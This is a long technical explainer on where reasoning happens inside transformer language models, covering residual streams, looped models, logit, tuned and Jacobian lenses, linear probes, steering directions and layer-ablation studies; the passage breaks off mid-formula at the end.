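# Where reasoning happens in transformers: layers, circuits and the effect of repeating layers

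## Layers, circuits and two ways of repeating them

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It passes the text through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Every layer performs the same kind of operation with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the design doesn't assign any layer a particular job. If a model can complete "the capital of the country that Sydney belongs to is" with "Canberra", the work happens somewhere in that stack, but the architecture doesn't show where. Researchers have tried to locate it by inspecting layers, removing them and, more recently, running some of them more than once. All of these methods depend on how a layer changes the numbers that pass through it.

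### From token to probabilities

The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, which holds one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. That vector is the first hidden state at the token's position, written $h_0$. Hidden states have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layer by layer the model then turns $h_0$ into $h_1$, $h_1$ into $h_2$, and so on up to $h_L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Each layer does this in two steps, which Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, write in essentially this form:

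$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so $h_l$ in these equations stands for the hidden states of all positions together. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel. Each head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's hidden state. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms each position separately.

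Both equations add to the old hidden state rather than replace it. A layer's contribution is therefore the difference $h_{l+1} - h_l$, and Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measure it this way in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* The last hidden state is the embedding plus everything the layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, so whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Layer 40 can use what layer 3 added even if the 36 layers in between did not use it.

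At the top, the output head normalises $h_L$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ with one column per vocabulary entry. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities:

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_{\mathrm{out}})$$

Because $h_L$ is a sum, the scores are nearly a sum as well. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) splits them into one term for the embedding and one for each attention and MLP step, treating the scale factor of the final Norm as given. These terms capture only what each layer adds directly to the output, so they are not enough to show which layers produced the answer. A layer with a tiny term may still supply something a later layer needs.

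Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers. It would pass the embedding straight to the output head, so it could only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any prediction that depends on more of the text requires layers.

### Circuits and blocks

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Elhage and colleagues studied very small models, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and expanded their equations into a sum of paths, each running from an input token through particular heads to the output. Their best-known finding is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has now reached "A" again, the head raises the score of "B". This takes two heads in different layers. A head in the lower layer records at each position which token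 came just before it. The induction head in the higher layer uses those records to find the position that followed the earlier "A", and copies the token there. Induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers, as one would expect, since the second step needs the result of the first.

A block is a run of neighbouring layers that a researcher chooses to treat as a unit. It is much cruder than a circuit because it is defined by position rather than function. A circuit may consist of one head in layer 5 and part of an MLP in layer 20, and a block of ten layers will usually contain pieces of many circuits along with components that have nothing to do with the task. So an experiment can show that a block matters without showing that it consists of a single circuit.

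Studies of repetition do not always distinguish blocks from circuits. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, a blog post of March 2026, the developer Ng calls blocks in the middle of the stack circuits, and says that a unit around layers 30 to 34 of the 64-layer model Qwen3.5-27B "performs a complete reasoning operation". Ng's evidence is that the model scores higher on certain tests when layers in that region run twice. This is evidence about a block, and showing that its layers form a circuit in the sense of Elhage and colleagues would require tracing the heads and paths inside it.

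### What studies call reasoning

The word "reasoning" covers at least four different things in this literature, and they make different demands on the layers.

One is following several hops. In the Sydney example, the model has to get from Sydney to Australia before it can look up the capital, so the layers that do the first lookup must come before those that do the second. This differs from knowing the facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models with repeated layers stored about as much knowledge as ordinary ones, roughly 2 bits per parameter, but did much better on tasks that require combining facts.

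In arithmetic without written steps, the model must produce a product or a cube root straight away. There is usually no stored fact to retrieve, and layers can in principle compute parts of the result side by side, so a block that is vital for chaining facts might contribute little. Ng's scans give a small example of tasks responding differently to the same change. In one scan, the single-layer repeat that most improved scores on EQ-Bench, a test of judging emotions in social situations, lowered the arithmetic score by 0.04. The gain on EQ-Bench was only 0.013, though, and each test had 16 items, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

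Many papers measure benchmark accuracy instead. A benchmark score combines reading the question, recalling facts, calculating and putting the answer in the expected format, so a change in the score does not show which of these improved. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to run its middle layers repeatedly. Going from 1 pass to 32 raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 25.6% to 52.0%, but its accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Easy rose only from 50.0% to 52.7%. A second version, first trained on 26 billion tokens of general web text, gained much more on ARC-Easy, going from 52.7% to 65.2% with the same change in passes. Which benchmarks improve with repetition therefore depends on the training as well as on the kind of question.

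Finally, a model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. It can therefore reason at greater length without any change in what each layer does. Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models and on versions of them that had learned to write long chains of thought. They located the depth at which layers stop mainly erasing and replacing the residual stream's contents and begin to reinforce them. For the 14-billion-parameter pair on GSM8K, that depth was layer 30 of 48 in both models. They attribute the better reasoning to longer text and see no sign of deeper computation per token, though they acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable.

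Researchers looking for reasoning in the layers mostly study what happens within a single pass through them. The usual term is latent reasoning, which means intermediate steps that the model carries out in hidden states without writing them down. A good score on a test that allows written working is weak evidence of latent reasoning, since the steps may be in the text.

### Running the same layers again

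A block's input and output are hidden states of the same size. McLeish and colleagues add that the layers share a representation space because every layer writes its updates back into the same residual stream. A block can therefore take its own output as input, and there are two quite different ways to do this.

Layer repetition means running some of a trained model's layers more than once, with the weights unchanged. Ng did this with seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) duplicated only the attention part of layers, with and without further training, and reported gains from doing so in the initial layers. During the original training, no layer received the output of a layer above it, so it is somewhat surprising that repetition can help.

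A looped model, by contrast, is trained by running the same block several times, measuring the error of the resulting prediction, and adjusting the shared weights to reduce it. An ordinary model, whose layers have separate weights and run once each, is called untied.

The two kinds of experiment provide different evidence about where reasoning happens. If repeating a block helps in a finished model, the result reflects how the layers divided the work when the model was trained without repetition. In a looped model, the designers chose which layers to repeat, and the weights then adapted to that choice. Such a model can show what repeated layers are able to learn, but it is less informative about what the middle layers of an untied model do.

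Effective depth is calculated the same way for both. A 4-layer block run 8 times has an effective depth of 4 × 8 = 32 layer applications, with the weights of only 4 layers. *LoopCD* (2026) gives the general rule for a model with $p$ layers before the block, $k$ in it and $l$ after it. With $d$ passes through the block, the model stores $p + k + l$ layers and applies $p + kd + l$. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) examines a finished Qwen3 model that runs a 4-layer block 8 times, with 15 layers before the block and 17 after it. Its 36 layers become 15 + 32 + 17 = 64 applications.

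Repetition saves storage for weights but no computation, since the processor has to carry out all 64 applications. Nor does the count measure how much the hidden state changes. In the Qwen3 case each pass is damped,

$$u_{j+1} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8}\right)u_j + \tfrac{1}{8}\,g(u_j),$$

where $u_j$ is the hidden state after $j$ passes and $g$ is the block. Each pass moves the state one eighth of the way towards the block's output. If the block adds much the same thing each time, eight passes together carry the state about as far as one undamped pass would.

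For looped models, "effective depth" means the number of layer applications, whether or not each one contributes anything. Hu and colleagues instead use the term for the number of layers that perform substantial new computation, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses it for the number of statistically distinguishable states that the residual stream goes through. By either of these last two definitions, an untied model's effective depth can be well below its number of layers.

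### Prelude, recurrent block and coda

Most looped language models keep some ordinary layers at both ends. The prelude turns the input tokens into a representation suited to the loop, the recurrent block runs repeatedly, and the coda converts the final state into a prediction. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, define the sequence as

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r),$$

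where $x$ is the input, $P$, $R$ and $C$ are the prelude, recurrent block and coda, $r$ is the number of passes and $p$ holds the output probabilities. The starting state $s_0$ is random noise. The prelude's output $e$ enters again at every pass, an arrangement called input injection, so the block always has the original question available alongside its own last result. Other models simply hand the state from one pass to the next. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) calls the two designs re-read loops and carry loops.

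Four looped models recur throughout this research:

- Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues, has 3.5 billion parameters, learned from scratch on 800 billion tokens, and loops a block of only 4 layers.
- Ouro, by Zhu and colleagues, comes in sizes of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, learned from 7.7 trillion tokens, and loops its entire stack without a prelude or coda.
- Retrofitted Llama, by McLeish and colleagues, began as the finished model Llama-3.2-1B, from which they removed two layers before training the rest to loop.
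- Parcae, by Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, has up to 1.3 billion parameters and limits how much of the old state each pass carries over, to stop hidden states from growing out of control.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares the layouts of all four families. The depths below follow from the counting rule.

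| Model | Prelude / block / coda | Passes in training | Layers stored | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2 / 4 / 2 | 32 on average | 8 | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0 / 24 / 0 | 4 | 24 | 96 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4 / 6 / 4 | 32 on average | 14 | 200 |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8 / 8 / 8 | 8 on average | 24 | 80 |

The pass counts for Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae are averages because the number of passes is varied at random during training, so that the models can work with more or fewer passes afterwards. Ouro's developers started with 8 passes and cut them to 4 when training became unstable. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as many operations per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

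Blayney and colleagues trace looped transformers, which share weights across layers, to the Universal Transformer (2019). *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) describes that model as applying a single layer repeatedly. Deep Equilibrium Models, also from 2019, solved directly for the fixed point, the state that another pass would leave unchanged. According to Zhu and colleagues, interest in sharing weights then fell as models grew larger. Theorists returned to looping in 2023 with a proof, recounted in *Looped World Models* (2026), that a looped transformer of constant size can simulate arbitrary programs. Huginn and Ouro brought the design to language models with billions of parameters in 2025, the retrofitted models followed late that year, and Parcae appeared in April 2026. By October 2026, several research groups had released looped language models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters.

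## Reading what a hidden state contains at each layer

The individual numbers in a hidden state are unlabeled, so researchers use readouts, procedures that turn a state into likely words, a category or a similarity score. Each readout depends on an assumption about how the model stores information, and its results can be misleading when that assumption is wrong.

### The logit lens

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied the output head to earlier hidden states as well as the last one, and named the method the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*:

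$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_{\mathrm{out}})$$

The input is the hidden state at one position after layer $l$. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at that layer.

A toy model has two-dimensional states and a vocabulary of three words, and the Sydney prompt produces the state $(7, 1)$ after a middle layer. Norm divides the state by the root mean square of its entries, which is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, and gives $(1.4, 0.2)$. Each word's score is the dot product of this vector with the word's column in $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. The softmax denominator is the sum of the exponentials of the three scores, which is 5.48.

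| Word | Column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ | Score | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 4.06 | 74% |
| Canberra | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1.22 | 22% |
| the | (−1, −1) | −1.6 | 0.20 | 4% |

If the remaining layers add $(-6, 6)$, the final state is $(1, 7)$ and "Canberra" gets 74%. The lens would then show the country at one layer and its capital at a later one, the kind of trace people look for when they study multi-hop questions.

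There is reason to expect this method to work in real models, because layers only add to the residual stream and information therefore tends to stay in the same coordinates from one layer to the next. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, but that the readings often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

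A model doesn't have to keep the same coordinates across layers, though. Suppose the toy model stored its middle state rotated by half a circle, as $(-7, -1)$, and a later layer rotated it back. No information would be lost, but the lens would now give "the" 82% and "Australia" 4%. *interpreting GPT* makes the same argument for arbitrary rotations. It also describes a case in which the lens was slow to show a word the model had access to. GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, but at the position where it made the prediction, "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers. The word was available at an earlier position all along, but a lens applied to one position doesn't show what attention can still fetch from another.

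The logit lens fails almost completely on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often just the input token. The lens is also systematically biased toward some words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution over the vocabulary differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

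### The tuned lens

In effect, the logit lens treats the additions of all later layers as zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the reading is off by a constant. If they also change the coordinates, no constant can correct it. Belrose and colleagues therefore give each layer a learned shift $b_l$ and a learned matrix $A_l$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\,W_{\mathrm{out}})$$

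Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, so that the lens's output comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The trained lens matches the model's prediction much better than the logit lens does, and it works on BLOOM. To check whether the lens depends on the same features as the model, Belrose and colleagues erased directions from the hidden states at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and compared the effect on the lens's output with the effect on the model's. The two effects agreed closely across directions, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

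The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final answer, so it can miss intermediate steps. In the toy example, a matrix that flips both signs would turn $(-7, -1)$ back into $(7, 1)$ and recover "Australia", but training favours a map that produces something like $(1, 7)$ and skips the country. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) observed this in Anthropic's models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from early layers onward and pushed "Mars" down the list. In roughly the first third of the network, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the shift $b_l$, which is the same for every input. An early correct guess from a tuned lens is therefore poor evidence that the layer has already worked out the answer.

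Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned map with a measured one. For each layer they average, over a thousand prompts, how a small change in the state at position $t$ alters the final state at that position and later ones:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies the hidden state $h_l$ by a matrix $J_l$ and then applies the output head. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) treats the logit lens as the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered those concepts best and the tuned lens worst. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token and the Jacobian lens worst, which suggests that a lens can be good at one task because it is bad at the other. The Jacobian lens also gives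 noisy readings in the first third of the layers and has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of that paper's core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

### The coda lens

Looped models with a coda come with a decoder already trained to read the loop's output. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, used it to inspect Huginn. Their coda lens sends an intermediate state $s_i$ through the coda $C$ before the output head:

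$$\mathrm{CodaLens}(s_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(C(\mathrm{Norm}(s_i)))\,W_{\mathrm{out}})$$

Researchers gave Huginn arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and used two lenses to read the state after each of the block's four layers, over 16 passes. After the fourth layer, the logit lens returned words like "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens mostly returned digits, while the coda lens returned general words such as "answer" and "clarification". Using either lens alone would make it look as if numbers vanish from the hidden state and come back once per pass.

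This is partly because the coda only receives the output of the block's last layer during training, so it isn't trained to decode the outputs of the other three. Lu and colleagues suggest that the last layer's output is also unusual because it has to work as input to both the coda and the next pass. When they later looked for intermediate results, they used the logit lens on the third layer and the coda lens on the fourth. Ouro has no coda, so the two lenses are the same at the end of its passes.

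A coda lens can also err in the other direction, because the coda computes as well as decodes. Huginn's coda has two layers, while the looped Qwen3 model in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* has a coda of 17, and the paper's decoding method sends states from earlier passes through all of them. The attention and MLP steps in those layers may produce an answer that wasn't in the state beforehand.

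### Cosine similarity and the layer mean

Other studies skip the vocabulary and ask how alike two states are. Cosine similarity takes two vectors and returns the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It is harder to interpret for hidden states because they do not spread evenly around the origin. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each state as a large vector $\mu$ shared by the whole layer plus a smaller individual part, and notes that two random states from one layer often have a similarity above 0.5. Subtracting $\mu$ first can change the result dramatically. For example, the states $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of $99/101 \approx 0.98$, but if the layer mean is $(10, 0)$,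 the remainders are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ and their cosine is −1.

The size of this effect varies with depth, which matters for any claim about where reasoning happens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computes the average state of each vocabulary token in GPT-2. The distance between these averages and the overall mean is about 0.8 times the mean's length in the early and middle layers, and about 0.3 times at the last layer. If the tokens' deviations from the mean $\mu$ have length $r\lVert\mu\rVert$ and are perpendicular to the mean and to one another, as unrelated vectors in many dimensions roughly are, the uncentred cosine between two tokens is $1/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.61 for $r = 0.8$ and 0.92 for $r = 0.3$. Raw cosine similarity would therefore rise towards the last layer even for unrelated tokens.

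Similarity scores can still mislead after centring. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced most of the similarity between any two tokens to a handful of "rogue" dimensions, and a dimension that varies widely will still dominate after the mean is subtracted. The result also depends on which texts are used to compute the mean, since an average over arithmetic prompts alone would remove whatever those prompts share. Some explanations of layer repetition rely on comparisons of the same sentence in different languages, which are reliable only if both problems are handled well.

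### Linear probes and selectivity

A lens can only report words. A linear probe can look for any property that a researcher is able to label, such as whether a word is a noun or which country a prompt implies. The researcher collects hidden states from one layer, labels them, and trains a classifier

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_l + b)$$

to predict the label, leaving the model itself unchanged. Accuracy on new examples then serves as a measure of how readable the property is at that layer. Because training picks the direction, a probe can find information that a logit lens misses: in the toy model it would learn the half-turned state as easily as the original.

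That flexibility also makes high accuracy ambiguous, since the probe may have learned the task on its own. Selectivity is a check on this:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on shuffled labels}$$

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses this version, averaging over ten random shuffles. The idea comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which uses a stricter control. They gave each word a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred, so a probe could score well by recognising words and memorising their labels. When the shuffling treats every example separately, memorising labels doesn't help with new examples, so the control accuracy mostly reflects guessing.

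Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model that predates large transformers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the larger one could have reached most of its score by memorising.

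The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity also depends on the representation as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the states came from a randomly initialised model.

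A failed probe is less informative than a successful one. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that failure shows only that a property isn't linearly readable where the researcher looked.

### Readable information and used information

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Later layers respond only to the directions their weights read. If a state is $(y, z)$ and every later layer reads only $z$, a probe can recover $y$ perfectly even though the model never uses it. Lenses have the same limitation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the logit lens after each pass of a looped model. It treats a high score as evidence about representation, not about cause, so it also uses interventions.

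The usual intervention is to delete the probe's direction from the state and see whether the model's accuracy falls. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this often removes very little information. Suppose the state holds the same fact twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ without loss. If the model relies on the first entry, its accuracy falls even though the fact is still in the state. If it relies on the second, its accuracy doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact.

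Jiang tested this on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting a single direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, including one where it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Jiang then deleted more directions until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89% in two pretrained models, compared with under 3% for deleting random subspaces of the same size. One of the models was Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. On the odd-or-even task, it lost just 0.02% of its accuracy when a single direction was deleted, but almost all of it when the whole subspace was deleted.

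In Jiang's comparison of layers, the probe worked best several layers above the one where deleting its direction did the most damage, and this was true of all the pretrained models. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, the tasks were simple, and the method cannot remove information that is stored non-linearly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model does its reasoning at the layer where a probe is most accurate.

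### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these ideas to reasoning itself. They had GPT-4o score questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning, and split them at 0.5. They added two sets of school mathematics problems to the reasoning side and two sets of factual questions to the recall side. At each layer they then took the mean hidden state at the last token of each question and subtracted one group's mean from the other's:

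$$r_l = \overline{h}_l^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \overline{h}_l^{\,\text{recall}}$$

Reasoning questions mostly had a positive cosine similarity with $r_l$ and recall questions mostly had a negative one, most clearly in the middle layers. In Llama3-8B, a question's position along $r_l$ had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score.

These results show only that the information can be decoded from the hidden state. To test whether it affects the models' answers, the researchers steered the models by replacing $h_l$ with $h_l + \alpha r_l$ at one layer, for every token of the question. They used a positive $\alpha$ for reasoning questions and a negative one for recall questions, and chose its size using separate validation data. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after steering on four of the six benchmarks.

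| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA (recall) | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Over all six benchmarks, 22 of the 24 scores rose and two stayed the same. Nearly all the large gains were on MMLU-Pro; scores on GSM8K rose by 0.8 to 4.1 points. Hong and colleagues also selected 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered wrong and whose states lay on the "wrong" side of the boundary. Steering raised accuracy on them from 0 to 0.21. Accuracy started at 0 only because they had selected questions the model got wrong, and random guessing would raise it to about 0.10, since MMLU-Pro questions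 have ten options.

The direction's meaning is less certain than the title implies. GPT-4o had instructions to add 0.5 to the score of any question containing numerical values, so $r_l$ may partly separate questions with numbers from questions without them. Hong and colleagues point out that the same direction works across subjects, question formats and languages, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because numbers appear in all of those too.

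Unlike probing results, the steering results show that layers above the intervention respond to this direction and that the response affects the answers. The study reports no comparison with random directions, which would show how much any push of that size changes the scores. Pushing one way helped on GSM8K and pushing the other way helped on the recall half of MMLU-Pro, which partly makes up for this gap because a generic disturbance would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But the researchers chose which way to push for each type of question, so the models did not have to identify the type. The models could write up to 200 tokens, so steering may have improved the written working rather than any latent reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show that reasoning happens in the middle layers. The direction could simply mark the type of question there, while the reasoning happens in the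 layers above or during later tokens.

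## Removing and disturbing layers to find those that reasoning needs

Lenses and probes read hidden states without changing them, so they can't show which layers a model depends on. Researchers test this by interfering with a layer while the model runs and measuring what goes wrong. Several such experiments have led to claims that reasoning happens at a particular depth, but the claimed depths differ.

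### Four ways to interfere with a layer

The most common intervention is to skip a layer, which means passing its input on as its output:

$$\bar{h}_{s+1} = \bar{h}_s$$

Here $s$ is the skipped layer and the bar marks a state from the altered run. Since a layer only adds to the residual stream, skipping it amounts to replacing its contribution with zeros, and many papers call this zero ablation. Some studies then measure accuracy on a benchmark. Others compare the next-token probabilities with the original ones, either by counting how often the top token stays the same or by computing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás and colleagues also measured how much a later layer $l$ changes what it adds:

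$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

$D$ is 0 if layer $l$ adds the same vector as before, and 1 if, for example, it now adds nothing.

Researchers can also swap two neighbouring layers, so that layer $l+1$ runs before layer $l$, and compare the outputs in the same ways. Both layers still contribute, so a small effect suggests that neither depends much on the usual order.

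A gentler method is to add random noise to the hidden state after a layer. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, scaled the noise to 10% of the state's own spread and scored each layer by the share of accuracy that the model lost:

$$\gamma_l = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_l}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the normal accuracy and $\alpha_l$ the accuracy with noise at layer $l$. A fall from 60% to 45% gives 0.25. Noise disturbs everything in the hidden state, including what earlier layers put there, while skipping removes only one layer's addition. A high $\gamma_6$ therefore means that the layers above layer 6 need an accurate state at that point. It doesn't show that layer 6 itself did anything important.

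Finally, researchers can subtract one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer. They record layer $s$'s contribution, $c_s = h_{s+1} - h_s$, in a normal run, replace $h_l$ with $h_l - c_s$, recompute only layer $l$, and measure the relative change in what it adds. This tests whether layer $l$ depends directly on layer $s$. Suppose layer 10 adds "Australia", layer 15 uses it to add "Canberra", and layer 30 uses only "Canberra". Subtracting layer 10's contribution from layer 30's input doesn't change what layer 30 adds, whereas skipping layer 10 does, because layer 15 no longer receives "Australia".

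### Most layers are dispensable for ordinary text

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of adjacent layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They ran the models on a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original top predictions without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

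The layers at the ends of the stack behaved differently. Without the first layer, the models spread their probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, but a much weaker one in GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues had run a similar deletion test a year earlier and found that only the first layer was crucial, since deleting any other barely affected how well the model predicted text.

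Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual stream explains this. Information can bypass any layer, so training can build many short paths that contribute to the prediction in parallel. Removing one layer breaks only some of these paths.

But agreement on ordinary text is a lenient test for reasoning, because most next tokens don't require several steps of inference. If a layer matters only at the one position in fifty where a calculation finishes, deleting it could leave 98% of predictions unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that averaging over many tokens can hide effects on particular kinds of token.

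### The four proposed stages of inference

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models go through four stages of inference, each covering a range of depth:

- In detokenization, the earliest layers join tokens into words and names. Attention to the five preceding tokens is strongest here, and the researchers found a head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B that gathers the pieces of multi-token words.
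- In feature engineering, which runs to about the middle, layers build up information about the text. Earlier studies found that probe accuracy rises in this range, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
- In prediction ensembling, layers turn that information into candidates for the next token. "Prediction neurons", MLP units that raise the scores of particular tokens, appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way up.
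- In residual sharpening, the last few layers adjust the result. Units that lower the scores of particular tokens now outnumber the prediction neurons.

Lad and colleagues don't call any of the stages reasoning. Working out an unstated intermediate fact would fit best under feature engineering, but the study didn't test that. Deleting and swapping layers mainly distinguishes the two ends of the model from the middle, and the evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages comes from the logit lens and the neuron counts. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and say that more than one stage can happen at once. Csordás and colleagues question part of the evidence for the first stage, because attention to the last five tokens may fall with depth only because later heads draw on a wider range of text.

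### Upper layers mostly refine the current prediction

Csordás and colleagues applied skipping to mathematics, where earlier work had found models most sensitive. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems and computed $D(s,l)$ for every pair of layers, taking the largest value over all positions and problems in case some layers matter only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, even though it changed the output probabilities about as much.

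They then skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The researchers conclude that the upper half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the current token and doesn't produce intermediate results that later tokens use. Logit lens readings support this, since they start to approach the final prediction at about the same depth.

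This is more informative about reasoning than measuring accuracy alone, because a chain of lookups requires later layers to use what earlier layers produced. In Llama 3.1 70B, most of that dependence is in the lower half of the layers.

If models solved problems step by step across their layers, harder problems should make use of higher layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score,

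$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

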